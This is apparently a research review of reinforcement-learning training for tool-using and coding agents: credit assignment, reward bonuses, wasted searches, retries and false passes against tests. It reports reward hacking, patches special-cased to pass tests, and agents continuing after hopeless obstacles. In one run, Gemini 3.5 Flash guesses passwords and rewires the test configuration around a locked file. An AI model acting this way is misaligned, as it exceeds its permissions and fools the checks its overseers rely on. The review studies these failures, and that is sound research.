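The simplest remedy is to choose better runs to learn from. *rStar2-Agent* samples twice as many runs as it needs, then keeps a random half of the failed runs and half of the correct runs, favouring correct runs in which a smaller share of calls had errors. With this selection, errors in correct runs kept falling instead of levelling off, and responses became shorter. *rStar2-Agent* does not subtract a penalty for errors, on the grounds that penalties are easy to exploit and harm exploration early in training.

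Wang and colleagues instead compute a second advantage from the fraction of a run's calls that executed, and combine it with the advantage from the outcome. This raised accuracy over outcome-only training in all six of their settings, including from 55.1% to 58.4% for Qwen3-8B on maths and from 31.2% to 41.2% in ALFWorld. Both remedies target calls that fail to execute. A search that returns the same page for the fifth time still runs without error, so adding such searches to a run lowers its share of failed calls.

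*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which makes three changes to the training update.

- **Advantage Projection** calculates the average advantage on tool tokens for each problem. If it is negative, the method adds the same amount to every tool token until the average is zero. In the worked example the average is −69 ÷ 440, or −0.16. After the correction, tool tokens in correct runs get +1.89 and those in wrong runs get −0.42.
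- **Decision Contrast** compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with that of runs that answered directly. It adds the difference to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. If only a few runs took one of the two routes, the method shrinks the correction.
- **Supervised Replay** stores tool calls from correct runs and trains the model to reproduce them in their original context, so that later updates are less likely to erase the skill.

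Replacing the uncorrected method with TACA raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3B model, from 42.6% to 46.0% for the 7B model and from 13.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. It also raised the unit-test score of a 1.5B model trained on programming problems from 42.0 to 53.7, and the share of tasks completed by one trained on a simulated shopping site from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the 1.5B model's maths average by about 3 points. In the first 100 steps of that model's training on MATH, 75.8% of runs used a tool and 86.3% of tool calls executed successfully.

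TACA protects tool use but does little to separate useful retries from spam. Advantage Projection raises the credit for every call by the same amount. Decision Contrast compares some tool use with none, so a tenth call gets the same correction as the first. Supervised Replay selects calls by the final answer, so it can store a failed call from a run that later succeeded. The maths runs had at most six turns, too few for long strings of retries to develop.

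### Credit for each part of a run

To reward one call and discourage another in the same run, training needs an estimate of what each call contributed. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, obtain one with a method called CARL, short for Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning. They divide a run into segments. In one segment the model writes a search or a program, in the next it extracts what it needs from the result, and in the last it answers. A critic, which is a small network attached to the model, estimates the probability of a correct final answer at every boundary. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate:

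credit for a segment = estimate after it − estimate before it.

For the last segment, the actual reward of 1 or 0 replaces the estimate after it.

Suppose the critic's estimate starts at 0.4. A search finds the right page and the estimate rises to 0.7, so the search gets +0.3. The model then copies the wrong figure from the page, the estimate falls to 0.5, and that segment gets −0.2. If the final answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and the last segment gets −0.5. The search keeps its +0.3 even though the run failed. The credits add up to −0.4, which is the reward minus the initial estimate, so CARL changes how credit is distributed but not the total.

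An identical search that adds nothing doesn't change the critic's estimate, so it gets a credit of about zero. CARL therefore removes the positive credit that a wasted call would otherwise receive in a successful run, but it doesn't penalize the call. Training discourages the call only if the critic has learned that the call makes a correct answer less likely.

Kumar and colleagues compared CARL with a version of Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents, in which a critic scores individual tokens. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The benchmark questions require combining several facts, and the table gives averages per question.

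| Benchmark | Calls: CARL | Calls: Search-R1 | Tokens: CARL | Tokens: Search-R1 | Correct: CARL | Correct: Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.57 | 1.91 | 1,193 | 1,837 | 47.9% | 42.8% |
| 2WikiMQA | 1.21 | 1.84 | 1,139 | 1,775 | 48.3% | 41.7% |
| MuSiQue | 3.28 | 3.48 | 2,511 | 2,682 | 30.4% | 22.1% |

Most of the reduction in tool calls came from questions that needed no search. CARL used a tool on 38.6% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly without tools at least once in five tries, while Search-R1 used one on 82.6%. CARL still answered more of these questions correctly, 87.0% against 77.2%. On the remaining questions, CARL used tools slightly more often than Search-R1. On MuSiQue, where nearly every question requires searching, CARL made only 6% fewer calls.

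The two methods also differ in how they handle tool results, since CARL replaces each result with the model's own short extract. To isolate the effect of credit, Kumar and colleagues varied only how it was assigned and kept the rest of CARL fixed, using a 3B model. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 40.9% when each segment's credit was the final reward minus the estimate before it. Under that rule, a segment's credit can't be negative in a successful run or positive in a failed one. Placing segment boundaries at random positions in the text gave an average accuracy of 42.2%. These tests support segment-level credit as a cause of the higher accuracy, but they did not measure calls, so other parts of CARL may explain some of the reduction in calls shown in the table.

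The method depends on the critic. When the critic was not trained separately beforehand, the 3B model's average fell to 39.8%. For the 7B model, this preparation took about 420 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the main training run. Even a trained critic's estimate rose after only 79.4% of successful extractions, so about a fifth of these good steps received no positive credit. The agents also averaged fewer than four calls per question, so the results don't show how well a critic would judge the fortieth attempt at a failing test.

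*ReAPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to retries. It lets a model retry a reasoning problem after a failed attempt and assigns credit to each attempt separately, so the failed attempt doesn't get the same credit as the one that worked.

### Feedback at a single turn

In a long run with hundreds of tool calls, a single mistake barely changes the final reward, so the reward gives training almost no information about that mistake. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of a coding model, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets a "Tool not found" error, and continues with valid calls.

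Cursor added a separate signal for such turns while keeping the outcome reward for the whole run. For the missing tool, the method works as follows:

1. It finds the turn with the bad call and inserts a short hint before it, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. It runs the model with the hint and records the probabilities of the next tokens. The name of the missing tool becomes less likely and the names of real tools become more likely.
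3. It trains the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only.

The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The correction applies only to the turn with the bad call, so it does not penalize good calls elsewhere in the run. Cursor used the method for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, but published no measurement of how much it reduced bad calls.

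The same approach could target retry spamming, with a hint such as "this search has already returned the same page twice". The trainer would first have to find the turns where retrying was a mistake. Software can detect a missing tool from the error message and an exact repeat from the log. But deciding whether a slightly different search was still worth trying requires judging what the agent could have known at that point.

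## What search and tool-using agents do when calls are free

Agents make many tool calls that they could have skipped. Ye and colleagues estimated the share of such calls in 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and code. Another model reviewed each call and marked it as removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, and still had the evidence for its answer. It marked 68.0% of all calls as removable, and 183 of the 221 runs (82.8%) contained at least one.

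A removable call is not necessarily a mistake, because the judge worked from finished runs and could see which searches had led nowhere, while the agent had to search to find out. A narrower definition of waste also gives a much lower figure. Ye and colleagues later had the judge label 7,964 calls that the 9B model made before and after they trained it to make fewer calls. Their rule for near-duplicates, described earlier, flagged 16% of these calls. For the model as released, the judge marked 61% of calls as removable. The judge agreed with the rule on almost every flagged call, but the rule can't be used to check the judge's labels on the rest.

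Ye and colleagues sort the waste into three forms. A run can contain more than one.

| Form of waste | Typical behaviour | Runs, out of 183 | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Searching off topic, confirming a settled fact, splitting one lookup into several | 166 | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | Same tool, nearly the same arguments and result | 116 | 68.1% |
| Unused evidence | A useful clue appears, and the agent searches elsewhere | 76 | 73.7% |

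The most common form is the least associated with wrong answers. We can also infer from the counts that wasteful runs without repeated calls rarely failed. Of the 166 runs in the first row, 70 ended in a wrong answer. Even if the other 17 wasteful runs were all wrong, the total would be 87 of 183. Of the 116 runs with repeated calls, 79 were wrong, which leaves at most 8 wrong answers among the 67 runs without a repeat, or 12%.

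Hard questions probably explain part of this difference, as with the maths retries described earlier. Repeats also use up the calls an agent needs to finish. In the main evaluation, 15.6% of the 9B model's runs reached the limit of 20 calls. These runs used 38% of all the model's calls, and almost all gave wrong answers.

The diagnosis shows how common waste is, but not what causes it. Removable calls appeared in 85.7% of the smaller model's runs and 80.2% of the larger one's. Ye and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the training objective matters more than ability. But two models from one family have much else in common, and the study used them as their developer had released them, with no version from before reward training for comparison.

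### What a single call changes

One can also measure the value of a call by checking whether it changes the agent's answer. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that handles both images and text. The model answered multiple-choice questions about images and could call tools that read text, find objects, crop the image or estimate depth. It had to pick an option immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls.

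Of the calls, 11.8% turned a wrong choice into a correct one and 9.9% turned a correct choice into a wrong one. The other 78.3% did not change the choice. The average call therefore raised the chance of a correct choice by only 1.9 percentage points.

This probe misses calls that help only at a later step. Cropping an image, for example, may not change the answer but may let the next tool read a small sign. The researchers therefore also tested the agent with many of its calls skipped, using a small classifier trained on the probe results to decide before each call whether to run it. The classifier cut the agent's calls from 2.73 per question to about 1, while average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 70.8% to 71.2%. A larger model went from 1.34 calls to 0.20 with its average accuracy unchanged at about 75%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 1.4 points on the two benchmarks with high-resolution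 images, so some of the skipped calls had been useful.

The agent was much worse at judging for itself whether a call was worthwhile. When asked to report this for each call, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

Extra calls can also do harm. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed the model images that contained a certain object and inserted a false tool report that the object was absent. The model's average probability of answering that the object was visible was 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a correct report. An instruction to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability after a false report only to 0.46.

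### Rewards that pay for calls

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward while training a 7B model that answers chemistry questions by looking up compounds and calculating their properties. Each question has a reference list of the calls it requires, 3.15 on average.

One version of the model trained with recall as its reward, meaning the share of calls on a reference list that the agent made with the right arguments. Three others used a reward based on F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. If the list has 3 calls and the agent makes 18 that include all of them, recall is 1, but F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (18 + 3), or about 0.29.

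| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Runs that hit the limit without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 on tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 on tool names and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 on tool names, plus values reported in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

All four versions started from the same model and trained for 100 steps. Training on recall reduced the share of calls that used a tool on the reference list from 85.1% to 19.7%. This is clear evidence that a reward can teach an agent to keep calling until something stops it, and that including precision in the reward prevents this.

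This result is not evidence about outcome rewards, however, because the recall reward ignored the final answer. An agent that stopped to answer gained nothing and lost the chance to match another reference call, whereas under an outcome reward a run that never answers scores zero. The agent was also not simply retrying failed calls. The repeat figure counts any second use of a tool, even with new arguments. The other half of the calls amounts to about nine different tools per question, so the agent seems to have tried most of the available tools.

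The average of 18.33 calls exceeds the limit of 16, which Dariani and colleagues describe as turns in one place and calls in another, without explaining the difference. The agent found 98.25% of the 3.15 reference calls per question, or 3.09, and these made up 19.7% of the scored calls. The score therefore covered about 15.7 calls per question, just under the limit. The other two or three may be extra calls that the agent wrote in a single turn, or calls that never ran.

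The same calculation shows that a model can make too many tool calls before this training begins. The released Llama-3.1-8B made about 7 calls per question in the same set-up. Training with the F1 reward on names and arguments reduced this to about 3.

That reward still allowed useful retries. In one training run, the agent misspelled an argument name, read the error, corrected the name and used the result in two further calls. With three reference calls, the failed attempt would lower F1 from 1 to 0.86, while giving up after it would result in an F1 of 0.

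*Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project by Srinivasan for a Stanford course, more directly compared outcome rewards with rewards for calls, though on a toy problem. Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, to choose between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. The network almost always succeeded with the right tool, compared with 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones without it.

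Srinivasan's outcome reward gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.01 per step. The network made 1.32 calls per task and answered 99.7% correctly. A policy that knows which tools each task needs and always uses them makes 1.30 calls, though Srinivasan calls the network's behavior overuse. An extra penalty of 0.05 per call reduced the average to 1.00 call per task and accuracy to 98.5%. Most of the reduction in calls came from easy tasks, where the tool adds little.

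A third reward gave 0.1 for every call to a suitable tool, and the network then made 8.1 calls per task out of a possible 10 steps. After the small step penalty, each such call added 0.09 to the reward, even if it repeated an earlier one. The outcome reward did not produce similar behavior. But every tool in the project worked the first time, so the network never had a failed call to retry, and the step penalty meant calls were not quite free.

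### Frequent and deliberate callers

In one study of language models, the best agents made fewer tool calls, though a low number of calls is not always a sign of good judgement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained 4B and 7B models to solve problems with a code interpreter. They compared several training recipes and tracked how much the agents wrote before each call, how often they called the interpreter, and how many of their calls ran successfully.

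The weaker agents mostly wrote little and made many calls, a pattern the researchers call reactive mode. The strongest agents wrote more before each call and made fewer calls. Over 70% of their calls succeeded, a much higher share than for the reactive agents.

The reward for these agents depended on calls as well as outcomes. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and each call added 0.1, up to a cap. The strongest agents became selective about calls even though the reward encouraged more of them.

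The comparison does not show that making fewer calls improved the models. A more capable model may need fewer attempts because its first program works. The training recipes also differed in how much one update could change the model and in whether they penalised very long outputs. Testing the effect of deliberation would require varying how much an agent thinks before a call while keeping the model and recipe the same.

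An agent may stop making calls even when it is offered a bonus for them. Yu and colleagues gave the same training to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained by its developer to reason at length. It hardly used the interpreter at the start, and its calls gradually fell to zero. The bonus probably failed because it cannot affect the advantages when no run in a group contains a call. When the researchers first trained the model on examples of tool use, it kept making calls but ended up performing no better than models without the long-reasoning training.

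### When agents call too little

Some developers reward tool calls because they think their agents give up on tools too early. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32B model on competition maths with a code interpreter. At first the model's programs often failed because it forgot to import a module, used an undefined variable or did not print the result. It was rewarded for the outcome and, by a small amount, for correct formatting. Its calls dropped quickly, and it went back to reasoning in text. As in the ReTool experiment described earlier, training mostly on the outcome reduced tool use instead of increasing it.

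The researchers therefore added a bonus to the reward:

bonus = μ × min(1, 0.1 × number of turns with a valid call).

The agent receives the bonus whether or not the answer is right. The bonus's weight, μ, starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by step 100 and reaches 0 at step 200. The outcome is worth 1 for success and −1 for failure, so even the full bonus cannot lift a failed run above a successful one. But in a group where every run fails, runs with more calls score higher, up to ten calls. This encourages practice early on, but if the bonus continued, it would reward spamming on tasks the agent can't do.

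The bonus's weight has to fall because, when it stayed constant, the agent learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it ran out of context before it could submit an answer, and its accuracy dropped. The fading bonus did not always help either. In the full method, which also retrains the agent on its own past successes, adding the bonus raised success in ALFWorld, the household text game, from 77.3% to 88.9% for a 1.5B model but lowered it from 90.6% to 85.2% for a 7B model.

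Agents can keep making many calls after the bonus for calling ends. Qin and colleagues also trained 7B and 14B search agents, which made about 14 calls per question at the end of training. A version of Search-R1 in the CARL comparison described earlier made 1.9 calls per question on HotpotQA and 3.5 on MuSiQue, two of the same seven question sets. Average accuracy was about two points above Search-R1's at both sizes, so the extra searching brought modest gains at best. For the 7B agent, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 46.9% on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts, but fell by 4 and 5 points on two sets of simpler questions.

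Once the bonus was gone, the outcome reward gave these agents little reason to cut back on calls. Retraining on past successes may also have preserved runs with many calls. The study does not report how many searches the agents made before training, or after training on the outcome alone, so it can't show how much each part of the training contributed to the number of searches.

*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) bases its case for more calls on how search engines work. A sensible query can miss the right page because the page uses another name for the same person or a different combination of keywords. The agent then has to reword the query, perhaps many times, and these retries are informed if each one tries a new wording.

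Nong and colleagues pay for searches only when the answer has some merit. A judge model scores the answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times that score. The agent then receives

bonus = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward.

For a fully correct answer, each call adds 0.0045 until the bonus stops growing at 30 calls. A half-correct answer earns half that bonus, and a wrong one earns none. A mostly correct answer with 30 calls scores 0.78, below the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls, so extra searching can't make up for a worse answer. The trainer also subtracts 0.05 for each repetition it detects in the run, up to 0.5. One repetition cancels the bonus from about 11 calls.

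This small bonus can still have a large effect on training. Suppose every run in a group gives a fully correct answer, but half make 10 calls and earn a reward of 0.945, while the other half make 20 and earn 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as large as those for wrong and right answers in the rainfall example. The formula therefore pushes the agent to search more on questions it can already answer, even if the first few searches were enough.

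Training raised the 9B agent's score from 51.1% to 59.8% on one search benchmark, from 32.0% to 35.9% on another and from 36.4% to 38.5% on a third. The trained agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, far more than the 30 at which the bonus stops growing. The number of calls rose during training and then levelled off. Nong and colleagues gave every version the same bonus, so we can't tell from their results whether the agent would have searched as much for the outcome reward alone.

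They did test how the agent stores what it finds. The main version kept all of its own reasoning and calls, but the full text of only the last five tool results. A version that kept every result made 29.5 calls per question and scored 49.6% on the first benchmark. The main version searched more and answered better, but its much shorter context may account for both. In 32 runs of more than 40 calls, a deleted result had contained evidence for the answer, and in 11 of those runs the agent had not carried that evidence into its reasoning. In shorter runs, it never lost such evidence.

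## What coding agents do when they can keep trying against tests

A coding agent can check its work more easily than a search agent can, because it can run tests after every edit. A failed test usually shows which line broke and what result the test expected, and the agent can use that information to choose its next edit. Twenty test runs in one session may therefore be ordinary debugging.

However, some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's code. If the source folder is read-only, no edit will make the test pass. A test suite also covers only some inputs, so a patch (a set of changes to the code) can pass and still be wrong. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks partly guard against this by hiding the grading tests and running them only after the agent submits. Before submitting, the agent can run the project's existing tests and its own any number of times.

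### Continuing after the evidence is in

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how long agents keep working on a task they cannot finish alone. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of bugs inserted into real Python projects, and added one of twelve faults to the environment. In some runs, only an administrator could change the source files. In others, the agent lost its sandbox, the isolated machine that runs its commands. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps.

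For each lasting fault, the researchers decided in advance what evidence an agent needed to know about the obstacle. For protected source files, the evidence was a refused edit, plus either information about who owned the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. For a lost sandbox, it was three connection errors in a row, because a temporary version of the fault produced the same error twice and then cleared. A program then found the first step in each run at which the agent had this evidence. This test is fairer than the removable-call labels in the previous section, which relied on hindsight.

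Six of the faults required outside help from the start. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence, by about step 7.5 on average. It then made another 38.9 calls on average, and a third of the runs continued to the limit. The agents could have stopped by submitting their work and marking it as unverified.

| Model | Calls after the evidence | Runs that reached the limit | Calls after the evidence, sandbox lost early | Exact repeats among those |
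|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0% | 17.0 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0% | 14.5 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 8.5 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 9.2 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 13.3 | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 36.6 | 73.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 74.0 | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 70.6 | 79.3% |

The first two columns of figures cover all six faults, and the last two cover only the early loss of the sandbox. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept trying for about equally long after losing it, but Kimi mostly repeated the same calls while Haiku kept changing them. A filter for exact repeats would therefore catch most of Kimi's calls but miss Haiku's. Haiku may still have been trying one hopeless approach with different commands.

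Some agents moved from useless attempts to forbidden ones. In one run with protected source files, Gemini 3.5 Flash had sufficient evidence at step 13. It tried to guess passwords at step 69, and at step 74 it edited the test configuration so that the tests would run substitute code in place of the locked file. It then kept working until it reached the limit. Chen and colleagues found forbidden requests, including ones the system refused, in 3.8% of all runs with these six faults and in 18.0% of Flash's. In each of those runs, the agent made at least one forbidden request after it had sufficient evidence.

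The researchers attribute the persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They did not compare any model before and after such training, so they cannot confirm this. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, which shows that not every capable coding agent has the habit.

The tools and instructions also affect how long agents keep trying. When the researchers gave the same models a tool for requesting human help and told them when to use it, the average number of calls made after the evidence appeared fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Kimi still made 45 calls after losing the sandbox, 82% of them exact repeats, and Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only a fifth of its runs.

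In a second experiment, an agent solved more tasks when it stopped to ask for help more often. Qwen3-Coder 30B worked on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real GitHub issues, with five faults in the environment that it could not fix. If it asked for help, a script repaired the environment and let it continue. It solved none of the tasks before a repair. When a program reminded it of the failures it had already seen, the share of runs in which it asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

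### When a second or third attempt is right

In the same study, some agents gave up too soon. Under one fault, the sandbox rejected two calls and then worked normally. With the help tool available, ten of 816 runs stopped to ask for help during this fault and left an empty patch, so all ten failed. Nine of them were by GPT-5.6 Terra, which the table above shows made the fewest calls after the evidence.

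All ten runs first hit the fault while using the file editor. In another 14 runs, the same two models (Terra and Kimi) hit it there and kept going. All 14 produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the hidden tests. Only four of the 14 runs tried the editor again. The rest switched to shell commands, so a second attempt can be useful without repeating the failed call. The tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but an agent that stops after two failed calls cannot get past a fault that clears on the third.

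Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed retry rule, again with Qwen3-Coder 30B on SWE-bench Verified. After a connection error or a certain kind of Git error, the harness tried again up to twice, waiting one second and then two. It repeated only commands on a short list of safe queries. For any other command, such as an edit, it instead sent a harmless check that the sandbox was responding, to avoid making the same change twice.

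The rule did not help the agent solve more tasks. The automatic retries got past every temporary fault that triggered them, but the agent recovered from the sandbox fault on its own in all 102 runs without them. With that fault, it solved 49 tasks without the rule and 46 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

When the sandbox failed permanently after the agent had edited the code, the automatic attempts failed in all 101 runs that used them. The agent solved 43 tasks with or without the rule. The number of runs that ended properly, meaning the patch was marked as unverified and a report named the fault, rose from 77 to 91 of 102 with the rule. Two more failures in the record may have made it clearer to the agent that the sandbox was gone. The increase is only suggestive, because its p-value is 0.016 before correction for six comparisons and 0.097 after.

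These results support allowing an agent a few retries after a fault that may be temporary, then having it try a different approach. They do not show that three attempts is the right number in general, because the researchers set the temporary faults to clear after one or two failures.

### Continuing, starting over or going back

If the agent's own edits caused the failure, it has to decide how much of its work to keep. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to proceed after a rejected submission. The agent can continue from where it is, start over with clean files and a record of its earlier failures, or go back to a checkpoint it chooses. Going back restores both the files and the agent's context to that moment and adds a note about what went wrong.

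The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned about the first requirement it had not met. Steps, time and tokens were unlimited, but a run ended after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The researchers also ran the three strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

| After a rejected submission | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
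|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start over | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Go back to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library and build a catalogue of data files without changing six deliberately broken files. The agent that continued ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote those six files. It tried to recreate them but could not match the originals. The agent that started over got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and after 26 restarts it still had not met every requirement at once. The agent that could go back also used the wrong setting at first. It then went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, changed the setting and completed the task.

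The checkpoint method depends on restoring the agent's context and files together and including a note about the failed attempt. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the method restored the context but not the files, so the agent's record no longer matched what was on disk. It fell to 51.2% without the note. Both rates are below the 62.2% for continuing without a restore. The result without the note resembles the earlier finding that small models repeat a failed call more often when the harness deletes it from the record. These agents also ran at temperature zero, which makes such repeats more likely.

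To compare the methods from the same position, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which continuing had already failed and tried each one again. Continuing rescued 8% of them, while going back to an earlier state rescued 30%. Further attempts from a bad state therefore helped sometimes, but much less often than attempts from a better one.

The size of the advantage probably depends on the tasks. The researchers built the 82-task set themselves, and many of its tasks include operations an agent cannot undo, which favours checkpoints. On Terminal-Bench, going back solved about four more tasks than continuing, while starting over solved seven fewer. Checkpoints also cover only the files in the agent's workspace, so restoring one cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment.

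The comparison does not show which strategy is most cost-effective, because the researchers report neither tokens nor prices. They measure run length by counting model and tool events. By that measure, improvement ended earliest for agents that continued, while agents that could go back kept solving more tasks as their runs grew longer, so part of their higher success came with extra work.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

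A coding agent that finally passes the tests may not have fixed the bug. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked data already used to train the agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories, all kept because their patches passed the tasks' tests. The model learned by imitating these runs, but the tests served as an outcome reward would, because they determined which behaviour it learned from.

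Rajan compared 873 of the passing patches with the real fixes. For each task, a language model wrote a short program that called the changed code with a range of inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. For 60.7% of the patches, the two versions gave different results on at least one input. For 19.4%, they differed on a case that the bug report describes.

Some of these differences are not mistakes, since they concern only the order or format of the output, which the bug report may leave open. A model reviewed the 169 patches behind the 19.4% and labelled 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear, which puts the share of wrong fixes at 6.9%. A second model labelled 56 of the same 60 wrong, along with 32 others. The share is therefore 6.4% if it counts only patches that both models labelled wrong, and 10.5% if it counts those that either did. No person labelled the cases. Rajan left out patches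 identical to the real fix, about 7% of those extracted, so the rates among all passing patches are slightly lower.

Some of the wrong patches were tailored to the tests. One added a special case for the exact path that a test checked. Another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Others were incomplete repairs that happened to pass the tests, such as one that loaded only 400 of 589 components.

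The rate varies by dataset. Using the same method, Rajan found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in R2E-Gym, another public training set, and 2.3% were wrong in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces.

These percentages are shares of the accepted patches, not the probability f that the tests accept a wrong patch, which drives the rise in false passes derived earlier. Estimating f requires assuming what share of submitted patches were right. If 40% were right and the tests accepted all of those, a 6.9% share of wrong fixes among accepted patches would imply an f of about 5%. Ten different wrong patches for the same bug would then have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass, if the errors were independent.

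Rajan did not record how many attempts preceded each patch, so the audit can't show this rise directly. A separate test in the same work comes closer to showing it. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 part of the real fix and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Each of three runs produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix on 28 or 29 tasks, and at least one run did so on 35 tasks.

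More attempts therefore found more gaps in the tests, but far fewer than if every task had had the same chance in every run. In that case, three runs would have found gaps in the tests for about 45 tasks. Some test suites are much easier to fool than others, just as some tasks are much easier to solve. The model was also trying to cheat, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an honest agent passes by accident.

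### Rewarding the agent for running tests

Developers might try to prevent false passes by rewarding an agent for careful testing. A 2026 student project at Stanford shows how this can go wrong. The students trained a very small network, with about 7,000 parameters, to direct a language model that repaired short Python programs. The network had at most 20 steps, and at each step it chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or finishing.

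One version earned 1 for finishing with all visible tests passing, minus a small amount for the tokens and test runs it used. Another earned the same 1 without the deduction, plus 0.02 for the first test run after each edit and 0.05 for each new valid test and each failing test it fixed. It lost 0.02 for repeating an action.

| | Reward with a deduction for use | Reward with bonuses for testing |
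|---|---|---|
| Test runs, as a share of actions | 8% | 31% |
| Finishing, as a share of actions | 19% | 4% |
| Average steps per task | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Held-out problems solved | 78% | 0% |

All five networks trained with the bonuses ended up solving none of the problems, although four of them had solved 80% to 90% early in training. A network could earn the bonus for running tests only once per edit, but it could make another edit to earn it again, or write more tests to collect other bonuses.

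This experiment is evidence about bonuses for activity, like the recall reward that taught a chemistry agent to keep calling tools, but it does not show that an outcome reward leads to test spamming. The version with a plain outcome reward solved 74% of the problems and barely changed during training. The experiment also used just 29 held-out problems, and the language model solved 79% of them in a single call without a network to direct it.

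### Training on the outcome alone

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a plain outcome reward can work for long coding tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps. A run earned 1 if the final state passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise, with no penalty per action. With up to 50 turns, the trained model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 22.8% for the original model.

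"Explore more" in the title refers to the number of separate runs at each task. As explained earlier, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every run passes or every run fails. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n runs contains both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a hard task with p = 0.05, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 34% with 8 runs and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues got a final score of 79.5% with 32 runs and 63.1% with 8, although the 8-run version also trained on only a quarter as many runs in total. Their advice to explore more is about how developers collect training data, and developers could follow it without the agent making any extra retries within a run.

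The researchers raised the limit on turns only after training. With 100 turns and nearly twice as much room for text, the trained model's score rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard tasks and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder set. The gains were largest on the most difficult tasks and on apps that had not appeared in training, which suggests some of the extra turns were useful. But the researchers also changed the sampling settings, including the temperature, so the larger budget may not explain the whole gain.

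They did not examine whether the longer runs tried new approaches or repeated old ones. Runs became shorter during training, which is some evidence against a growing habit of retrying, but only weak evidence, because a run can also shrink when the agent writes less at each turn. Late in training, almost every run on the training tasks succeeded, so most groups gave no signal. In those groups, the reward could neither encourage nor reduce wasted calls.

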